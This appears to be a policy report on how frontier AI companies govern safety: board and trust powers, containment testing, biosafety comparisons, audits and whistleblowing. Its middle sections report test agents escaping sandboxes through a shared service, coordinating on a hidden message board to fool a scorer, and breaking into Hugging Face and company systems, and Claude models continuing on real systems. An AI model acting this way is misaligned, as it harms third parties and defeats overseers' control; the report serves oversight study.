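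Astra seems to have reached customers within weeks or a few months. Explaining why Anthropic's growth slowed between July and September, Mowshowitz mentions that Astra was impressive and that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore gained on a close rival in the same quarter that it paused part of its training. This suggests that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without falling behind, and many safety problems would need no longer than that. But the pause was too short to refute Anthropic's argument that a developer who stops alone will fall behind.

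### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Managers made the decision about Astra, and nobody above them is known to have objected. OpenAI's November 2023 crisis is the main evidence of what happens when a board and a chief executive disagree.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors had a duty to the organisation's mission, not to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors had no vote. But *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could legally have kept Altman out, but the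 company would have had hardly any staff left. They took him back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate Sam Altman's dismissal concluded in 2024 that neither product safety nor the pace of development had caused it. Press reports had linked the dismissal partly to safety concerns, and the crisis is often described as a defeat for safety. The directors gave employees very little explanation. They might have kept the support of more employees if they had had better evidence and could have pointed to a specific danger.

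In a paper that Gioino describes, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli firm permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. It later spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried concludes that such directors can hurt both investors and their own cause.

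Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had ever given guardians of this kind power over investors. The arrangement failed at two and is untested at the third, Anthropic, so there is little evidence to generalise from. In both failures, the guardians made one large, sudden decision that threatened many people's money. A power to delay one model for a month gives employees and investors much less reason to revolt, so it may last longer.

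### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

OpenAI moved partly in that direction when it restructured in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its power to appoint every director.

Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or halt a release even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI identified the chair as Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

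On paper, the committee's power is stronger than anything at Anthropic or Google, because it can act on a single model without dismissing anybody. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also have a legal interest in the agreement, so a manager who ignored the committee could have to answer to a state government as well as to a few part-time directors.

The committee is less independent than its powers suggest. Gioino writes that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so most of the people who would have to support the committee in a dispute are also responsible for the business. The Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. The committee also relies largely on management for information about models, so it might never raise a dispute if nobody told it about an alarming test result. Fried thinks that the present directors are unlikely to do anything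 drastic, but that their successors would be no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. He means this as a warning to investors, but someone more worried about unsafe releases could take it as reassurance that the legal power is real.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect directors but has no power to stop a model. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees chose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and they elect their own successors.

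Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They would probably need advice to tell a sound Risk Report from a weak one, and much of that advice would have to come from the company.

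The LTBT can also lose its majority if a board seat is vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before any stock listing. The LTBT was entitled to elect directors to four of the seven seats, but one of those four was empty. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held the other three. The remaining directors were Dario Amodei, the CEO, his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and an investors' representative. If the two groups had disagreed, the vote would have been tied at three each, and the CEO breaks ties. Dario Amodei and his allies could therefore have defeated all the LTBT's directors in a vote while the seat was empty.

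Even a full set of directors would be slow to act on a particular model. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they objected to Heron's release, they could advise the company against it, ask for an outside review, or replace directors in the hope that the new ones would overrule the CEO. Replacing directors would probably take longer than the time left before the release. The trustees can withhold their approval only when the Risk Report relies on comparison with competitors.

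In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to protect its founders from pressure by outside shareholders. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the LTBT does not choose. The share carries no right to profits, and its percentage of the votes does not fall when Anthropic issues more stock. The public can buy Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the votes on these matters.

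Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic is unusual in that its founders control the shareholders' vote while a separate trust elects most of the board.

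If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Outside investors would therefore decide any shareholder vote on safety that split the founders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic after that.

It is harder to establish whether anyone can abolish the LTBT. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust under terms the company had not published. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He approves of this "kill switch" because he thinks trustees who can lose their position will not go too far. But loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation, which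 requires the trust's consent to convert its special share. The mechanism is presumably in the trust agreement, which is not public.

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees vote with them. Employees will receive a class of shares with votes on certain limited matters. If this reading is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Employees could refuse to join the founders if they believed management was reckless, but they could also help the founders defeat the trustees because they wanted the next model released or were about to sell shares.

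### Which powers would survive a dispute?

Within management, the RSO looks like the strongest check at any of the three companies, because the CEO and the RSO approve Risk Reports together. But Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if they disagree, who appoints the RSO, or who can dismiss one. A chief executive who wanted Heron released could look for a new RSO. The first two RSOs, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders, which would have made them hard to remove, but they also belonged to the small group whose company the policy is meant to restrain. An RSO from outside that group would need written protection, such as a rule that only the board can dismiss the RSO.

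OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, so it has less power to lose. A chief executive could still find its recommendations awkward to reject if the board's committee saw each one. At Google, no body outside the company's management has a special right to stop a model. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes in Alphabet, and Brin has been urging DeepMind's staff to move faster. If a council blocked Gemini, the block would last only as long as executives tolerated it, and those executives ultimately answer to Page and Brin.

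| Power | Likely opponent | How the opponent could win | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO refuses approval | CEO | Replace the RSO, or change the policy with the board's consent | Only if the board supports the RSO |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group objects | CEO | Reject the advice | No, but the board could find out |
| Google's council rejects a safety case | Senior executives | Overrule or reorganise the council | Doubtful |
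| The Foundation's committee halts a release | Management and staff | Withhold information, threaten to leave, or renegotiate its terms | Probably, for a short delay |
| The LTBT replaces directors | Founders and employees | Outvote the trust, if Mowshowitz is right | Uncertain |
| Anthropic's founders accept lower profits for safety | Investors | Sell their shares | Yes, while the founders agree |

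These judgements assume a serious disagreement about one model. Most disputes will be smaller, and a manager may give way just to avoid explaining a rejected warning to the board. The advisory powers therefore probably matter more in daily use than the table suggests. They would matter even more if companies published how often the people who hold them objected and what happened next.

### Pressure from a stock listing

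Outside shareholders will have almost no formal power at Anthropic. The company warns buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. They can still sell their shares, and a falling price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its enormous computing commitments. It would also make employees poorer, and the founders might need employees' support against the LTBT. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own stakes, which may make them less sensitive to the price, but the company would still have to pay for its computing.

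A listing also has advantages for safety. A public company must warn investors about serious risks and can face lawsuits if the warnings are misleading. An executive who hid an alarming test of Heron would take a personal legal risk that hardly exists at a private company. But the duty to disclose could discourage managers from ordering a test whose result they might have to publish.

OpenAI had also been preparing to list its shares, but decided not to in 2026. Altman gave safety as the reason. New shareholders who had paid a high price might well have objected to a training pause like the one in August. But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Many of its executives had just left, and it would have had to describe the attack on Hugging Face in a prospectus within months of the attack. The decision would be better evidence of caution if OpenAI had named the safety work it wanted to finish first,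 so that outsiders could check whether the work was done before it listed.

The delay also postpones a test of the 2025 agreement. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company went back to the attorneys general to ask for different terms. Investors would have most reason to dislike the Foundation's power to appoint every director and its committee's power to halt a release.

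## How is containment research supervised, and what happens when it fails?

To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, a company has to let it try. Researchers usually run such tests with the model's normal safeguards off, so the test itself is dangerous, and it happens well before the people who decide whether to release the model see any results. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of this kind reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI raised the alarm eight days after the break-in began, after missing several earlier chances to stop the models.

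### Six decisions that need an owner

Suppose Heron, the invented model, is due to take a hacking test. Somebody has to approve the test and decide what Heron is allowed to access. While it runs, somebody has to watch it, and somebody must be able to stop it at any hour without asking the researcher, who has a deadline to meet. If Heron gets out, somebody has to tell the people it has harmed, and somebody has to decide whether the test can start again.

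One person shouldn't make all of these decisions. The researcher who designed the test knows it best but also wants it to finish. A security engineer can judge the sandbox but may not know what a model tends to do when it gets stuck.

No leading company appears to have published a full list of who makes which decisions about containment research. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed the most, largely because both had to explain accidents. Google does not seem to have named anyone who approves or stops hazardous tests.

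| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the experiment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Limiting access | Security rules for research systems; no named owner | Whoever runs the test must check the sandbox first |
| Watching the run | Automated monitors that page security and research staff | Automated monitors that alert a person |
| Stopping it | Staff who receive the page | The monitor ends a single task; no named owner for a whole programme |
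| Telling outsiders | Promised in a revised response plan | Not disclosed |
| Approving a restart | Promised in the same plan | Not disclosed |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox and intended to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. But the agents could all install software through a shared internal service, and they found ways to exchange messages and get online through it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer accompanying technical report.

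| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the software service during a hacking test | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
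| 8 July | Got back online and started a new message board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Asked Hugging Face whether its intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

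Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

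Many of the tasks could not be solved honestly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Someone approving the experiment could have asked whether each task had a solution and removed those that didn't.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system of unknown origin. By then the company had closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The agents had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

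Its investigators wanted AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the safety filters of commercial models blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They instead used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. An AI company could help victims investigate quickly by arranging vetted access for them before an accident.

OpenAI's delay was eight days counting from the break-in, 11 from when the agents got back online, and nearly eight weeks from the first sightings in May. The agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the break-in at Hugging Face, triggered the alert on 19 July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found an OpenAI server's address in their evidence. OpenAI's staff told others quickly once they understood what had happened.

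### Why the early warnings failed

The on-call staff who investigated on 27 June found the message board and traced it to the test. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered. They had not received the internal team's observations from May either. OpenAI had the relevant facts in at least two places before it restarted the tests on 7 July.

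OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the attack mainly as a security issue. The responders took sensible steps: they removed exposed credentials, blocked the known route to higher privileges and reported a flaw to the software's supplier. An alignment researcher might also have asked why the agents were hunting for flaws and sharing them, and expected them to look for another way out. The agents found one within about a day of the restart.

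Ignoring the warnings in May might also have made the model worse. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model trained while the earlier board was running. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication had become more common over one of the training runs that contributed to this model, and that training had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems. Training can therefore teach a model to repeat what an uncorrected lapse in containment allowed, which is a reason to stop a training run sooner than an ordinary computer job.

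OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. The company calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from this attack. Staff might also have failed to act on the alert, as happened on 27 June.

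### What OpenAI changed

The clearest change is that OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would no longer be enough. The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common, since each one interrupts somebody's work. Anthropic's experience with its training environments also shows that reviewers can get used to dismissing warnings.

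OpenAI also now requires monitoring of any training or test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It is building a way to halt every test of a given type at once, which would have helped in July. On July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the model family involved, but six days later it found another version still running.

The revised response plan will specify which teams must respond and who can pause a run, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. It rightly focuses on these decisions, which are the ones that went wrong. But when OpenAI described the plan in August, weeks after moving its safety teams under a new executive, it had not yet published which posts would hold these powers. A rule that "the safety, security and research teams" should pause an experiment can still leave each team waiting for another to act.

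The Safety Advisory Group and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the repairs. OpenAI had promised in its first public statement to take its findings to both bodies once it finished its review. There is no sign that either body approved the test beforehand or took part in the decision to restart it on 7 July.

Nobody independent has publicly examined those decisions. Wijk and colleagues saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that, apart from redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

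In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation even more worrying than the attack. Those limits matter most for questions about management, because a transcript can show what an agent did on 27 June but not why an engineer let it carry on. According to The Decoder, METR has since asked that investigators be able to interview staff, run the models themselves and search the training data.

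Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the researchers are right, the people who can stop a test will matter more as the models improve.

### Anthropic's incidents

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

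Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test systems, run by an outside company called Irregular, were connected, so the models did not need to break out. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, an older model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued even after concluding that the system was probably real. A second model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, after wrongly reasoning that it was still in a simulation. The third and newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

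Nobody made sure the connection was closed before the tests began. Either company could have checked, but each seems to have relied on the other's understanding of the arrangement. Anthropic later wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule when a contractor runs the test, because the company supplying the model knows most about what the model might do.

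Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find events as rare as the six bad runs among these 141,006. Reading a random 1% of the runs would have given reviewers only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six, and reading 10% would have raised that to about 47%.

Anthropic stopped sooner than OpenAI had in June. It started the review on 23 July, found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and halted all its hacking tests that day without waiting for confirmation. It identified the three cases the next day, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three victims. The two it reached had not detected anything. Stopping was easier for Anthropic because it knew what had just happened at OpenAI, and because a few days' delay mattered much less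 to it than it would have to a company preparing a release.

The company has restarted its internal and external hacking tests under new rules. It asks outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable and to state limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", instead of as facts that might be false. Some of its riskier training environments were still waiting for a manual review in late August.

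Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it thought the models' reasoning and recklessness had also contributed. As at OpenAI, the revised explanation made the incidents a problem for the people who study models as well as those who configure networks.

Outside testers have had similar trouble. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Moving a dangerous test out of the company may therefore reduce the conflict of interest without making the test safer.

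### How biology laboratories approve dangerous work

Biologists have faced the same problem for decades, because a vaccine researcher may have to grow the virus that the vaccine is meant to stop. In the United States, an institution that receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for genetic engineering research must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee reviews planned experiments and must approve the riskier ones before they begin. A few also need NIH approval.

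The committee has at least five members. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community, and scientists may not take part in approving their own projects. The committee still isn't fully independent, because most members may be colleagues of the person seeking approval. When the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes in 2004, it found that many rarely met or would not provide proper records.

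Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults, and level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola, which researchers handle inside sealed cabinets or while wearing sealed suits. The level depends on both the microbe and the procedure, so an experiment that sprays a virus into the air may need stricter precautions than one that keeps it in a tube. For work at the two highest levels, the institution must also appoint a biosafety officer, who inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and sits on the committee.

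A separate federal programme controls "select agents", which are especially dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax. Laboratories that hold them must register, accept inspections and name a responsible official. They must report a theft, loss or release immediately and follow up in writing within seven days. The government can suspend a laboratory's registration, so the institution does not always decide when work restarts.

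### The CDC's failures in 2014

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, helps run the select agent programme and had some of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. In June 2014, one of them prepared anthrax samples with a method that nobody had shown to kill the bacteria reliably, then sent them to laboratories with fewer precautions. Staff discovered the mistake about a week later, when a scientist happened to notice bacteria growing on plates that should have been sterile. Dozens of employees might have been exposed, but none fell ill.

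The CDC's investigators mostly blamed the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. Someone reviewing a plan could have asked why the team was using a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked. The same laboratory had also had a warning in 2006, when it sent out anthrax material that it wrongly believed contained no live bacteria.

The second failure that summer more closely resembled OpenAI's. A CDC influenza laboratory accidentally contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu virus with the much deadlier H5N1 strain and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. Scientists there told their CDC counterparts about the contamination in May, but the CDC's leaders did not hear about it until July, more than six weeks later. The virus had stayed inside high-containment laboratories, which may have made the mistake seem less urgent to the people who knew.

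The CDC closed both laboratories and stopped all transfers of biological material from its high-containment laboratories. A working group reviewed each laboratory's procedures before transfers could resume, so the scientists who wanted to restart did not make that decision themselves. In 2015 the agency created a senior post for laboratory science and safety that reported directly to its director. Outside advisers found that leaders' commitment to safety had been inconsistent and that some staff feared the consequences of reporting accidents.

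These changes did not work at once. In December 2014, before the new post existed, a CDC technician may have been exposed to Ebola after a colleague moved the wrong samples out of a level 4 laboratory. The technician did not become infected.

### The current US rules

Biosafety committees and the select agent programme remain the basis of the American system. The rules are less settled for the most controversial research, "gain-of-function" work, which can make a pathogen more dangerous or easier to spread. The government paused funding for some of this work in October 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case federal review in 2017. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

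The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days and to pause federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The White House missed that deadline, and at the end of 2025 scientists were still waiting for the new rules.

The system also relies heavily on conditions attached to federal funding. A private company that uses its own money and doesn't work with the listed pathogens can avoid much of the oversight, though many such companies follow the NIH rules voluntarily. The 2025 order called for a plan to cover privately funded work. AI companies pay for most of their own research, so rules attached to grants would not reach them either.

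### What AI companies have copied

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the four biosafety levels. These classified models and mainly determined how to protect the weights and limit what customers could do, whereas a biosafety level also governs the experiment, including the room and the procedure. OpenAI's new monitoring rules are closer to biosafety levels because they require more supervision when the model under test is more capable.

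| Part of the biological system | Closest equivalent at AI companies |
|---|---|
| Containment level for each experiment | Partial: stricter sandboxes and monitoring for riskier work |
| Committee with outside members that approves experiments | None disclosed |
| Biosafety officer who inspects laboratories | Partial: security staff and on-call responders |
| Reports to a government body within a deadline | Partial: voluntary disclosures and some new legal duties |
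| Restart approved by someone outside the laboratory | None disclosed |

The lack of a review committee is probably the easiest gap to fill. A committee could approve a type of test for models up to a certain capability, and require a new review when the model, the sandbox or the available tools changed. It wouldn't have to approve each of the tens of thousands of agents in a test, just as a biosafety committee doesn't approve each test tube. Two members on call could handle urgent requests. The members would need enough expertise to question the plan, and at least one should work outside the company.

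Such a committee might well have missed the unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents used. But it could more easily have asked why supposedly isolated agents shared a service, why the monitors were off and what would happen when agents were given impossible tasks. For Anthropic's tests, it could have asked Irregular to show that the internet connection was closed.

Requiring separate approval to restart tests would have helped most at OpenAI. By 7 July the company knew that agents had taken over an internal service. An approver from outside the testing and security teams could have asked for everything the staff had seen since May, including the message board. Gathering those reports might have taken a few days, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days after the tests resumed.

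## Who checks that a company's safety organisation works?

Few AI companies have said that internal auditors check their work on catastrophic risks. Employees can report problems, and outsiders review some tests and score published policies, but hardly any of these people routinely see how a company makes its decisions. In December 2026 six companies agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits.

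### What an internal auditor would examine

In his 2023 proposal, Schuett uses "internal audit" only for the third line of the three lines model, though people often use the term for any check by a company's own staff. The head of the third line, the chief audit executive, typically reports to the board's audit committee. Even thorough testing of Heron, the invented model, by a safety team is not internal audit in this sense. An auditor would check whether the team ran the tests that company policy requires, whether managers received the full results, and what they did with them.

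The chief audit executive proposes what to examine over the coming year, and the board approves the plan. The 2025 design study by Gomez and colleagues divides the possible audit subjects into three levels.

| Level | What an auditor might ask about Heron | Cost and disruption | How quickly the answer goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the hacking tests measure what Heron can really do? | High | Quickly |
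| System | Do alerts reach somebody who can stop a test? | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Did the person with release authority see the bad results? | Low | Slowest |

Governance audits are cheap because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but a company can pass one while its technical controls are failing. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for incidents, yet in 2017 attackers exploited a known software flaw that it had left unpatched. A system audit can establish whether monitors would catch a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

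A company that can afford only one kind of audit should probably audit its systems. Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters and OpenAI's mishandled alerts were both failures in the companies' systems. Auditors also have decades of experience checking access controls, logs and incident response in other industries, so a systems audit needs fewer of the scarce specialists who understand the newest models.

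Schuett expects an internal audit function to find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The benefit to directors may be the largest, since they otherwise learn about dangerous models mostly from the managers they are supposed to supervise. Studies of other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results. This is weak evidence that internal audit would make AI companies safer, because well-run firms may be more likely to hire auditors, and preventing fraud is very different from preventing a catastrophe.

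He also notes that audits slow people down, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that audits depend on auditors being skilled enough to recognise a bad practice. An auditor who accepts a safety team's account of Heron's tests because the mathematics is too hard to question would give the board false confidence.

### Employees or hired auditors?

Internal auditors learn how the company's systems work and can check for years whether managers fixed what they promised to fix. Using them also keeps confidential information inside the company. But outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially, and many of the people with the right technical knowledge will come from its safety teams. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before such people audit controls they helped design.

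An outside firm can start sooner than an in-house team and has seen how other companies handle the same problems. However, it knows less about how the company works, and the company has to send it sensitive information. The firm may also hope to sell the company consulting services, which gives it a reason to avoid a critical report. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, then used a mix of outside and in-house auditors, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

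Gomez and colleagues prefer that AI companies have a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. The most sensitive material could then stay with the executive, while outsiders take part in the audits where credibility matters most. This seems sensible provided the board controls the executive's pay and dismissal. Otherwise the person choosing the outside experts would depend on the managers whose work those experts will criticise.

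### How often, and with access to what?

In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. An AI company that releases a major model about every 110 days would release about three between annual audits. Auditing everything each quarter would be hard to sustain, because the interviews and document requests would take time from the safety staff whose work the auditors want to protect.

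After an accident or a sudden jump in a model's abilities, auditors can carry out a narrower review in six to eight weeks. They can also automate some checks and run them continuously, which works best for systems that already produce logs. Anthropic's filters were off on some platforms for about 11 months, so with annual audits, the problem could have gone unnoticed for nearly all of that time. A program that compared the number of conversations on each platform with the number the filter had processed might have exposed the gap within a day, but someone would have had to check that it covered those platforms.

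Professional standards call for giving auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI company, that could include model weights and details of the company's defences, which thieves would also want. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds: structural information such as organisation charts and board minutes, written procedures, operational records such as interviews and incident reports, and technical material such as logs and weights.

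An auditor who sees only organisation charts and written procedures can confirm that a company has good rules, but not that anybody follows them. At OpenAI, the on-call staff who found the agents' message board in June did not get that information to the leaders who handled the outage in July. An auditor would have learned this only by reading the incident records and asking both groups what they knew.

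Companies have already tried some ways of sharing confidential information safely. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received access to the private reasoning of two OpenAI models for a limited time and at a limited rate. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing another model, gpt-oss-120b, from documents alone. The documents were enough to judge the method, but not whether staff had applied it properly. When auditors can't see the evidence they need, professional standards let them offer only "limited assurance", and they should explain to the board what was missing.

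### Which companies have internal auditors?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for internal audit in the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. Microsoft came closest, because its framework falls under corporate rules that include independent internal audit. It is unclear whether Microsoft's auditors examine the dangers of its models or only whether staff followed procedure. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised internal audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic mentioned compliance reviews but no audit department.

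Seven of the frameworks scored zero on internal audit, including those of OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Some of these companies certainly have internal auditors, as large listed companies usually do. It is unclear from the frameworks whether those auditors ever examine dangerous-capability evaluations or only accounts, contracts and ordinary computer security.

Anthropic's planned stock listing might therefore give it an audit department without solving the problem. The company's Stress-Testing Team already criticises individual risk assessments, which is useful but narrower than checking the whole safety organisation. For example, the team could find a weak argument in a report on Heron without learning that an urgent warning about Heron had gone unread for a week.

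### Reporting a concern at Anthropic

Employees are at a company every day, unlike auditors, who see it only from time to time. Anthropic has a written policy for staff who suspect that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. It released the current version internally in February 2026 and publicly on 24 March, according to its update log.

Employees can send a report to any of several recipients, and can stay anonymous by using NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports usually go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who also approves decisions about models, so an employee may need to report the person who receives the reports. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, complaints about the RSO's conduct go to one or more directors. The reporting policy forbids retaliation and provides for quarterly updates to the board, so a manager can't keep every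 complaint from the directors indefinitely.

The March version added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might count as a violation. The informal option could matter because an engineer who is unsure whether a skipped test breaks the policy may be reluctant to accuse a colleague but willing to ask.

AIWI, an organisation concerned with whistleblowing at AI companies, points out that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under company policies that were not public when AIWI wrote its analysis. The channel seems to be open to research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, which helps because outsiders may notice things that employees have got used to.

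The reporting channel covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, so an employee alarmed by Heron's hacking ability might have no breach to report. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so staff can no longer report it for breaking that promise. Weakening a policy also weakens any reporting channel tied to it, even if the reporting process itself improves.

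### OpenAI's exit agreements

A reporting channel is of little use to former employees, some of whom know the most. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from ever criticising the company or revealing that this ban existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, according to the New York Times.

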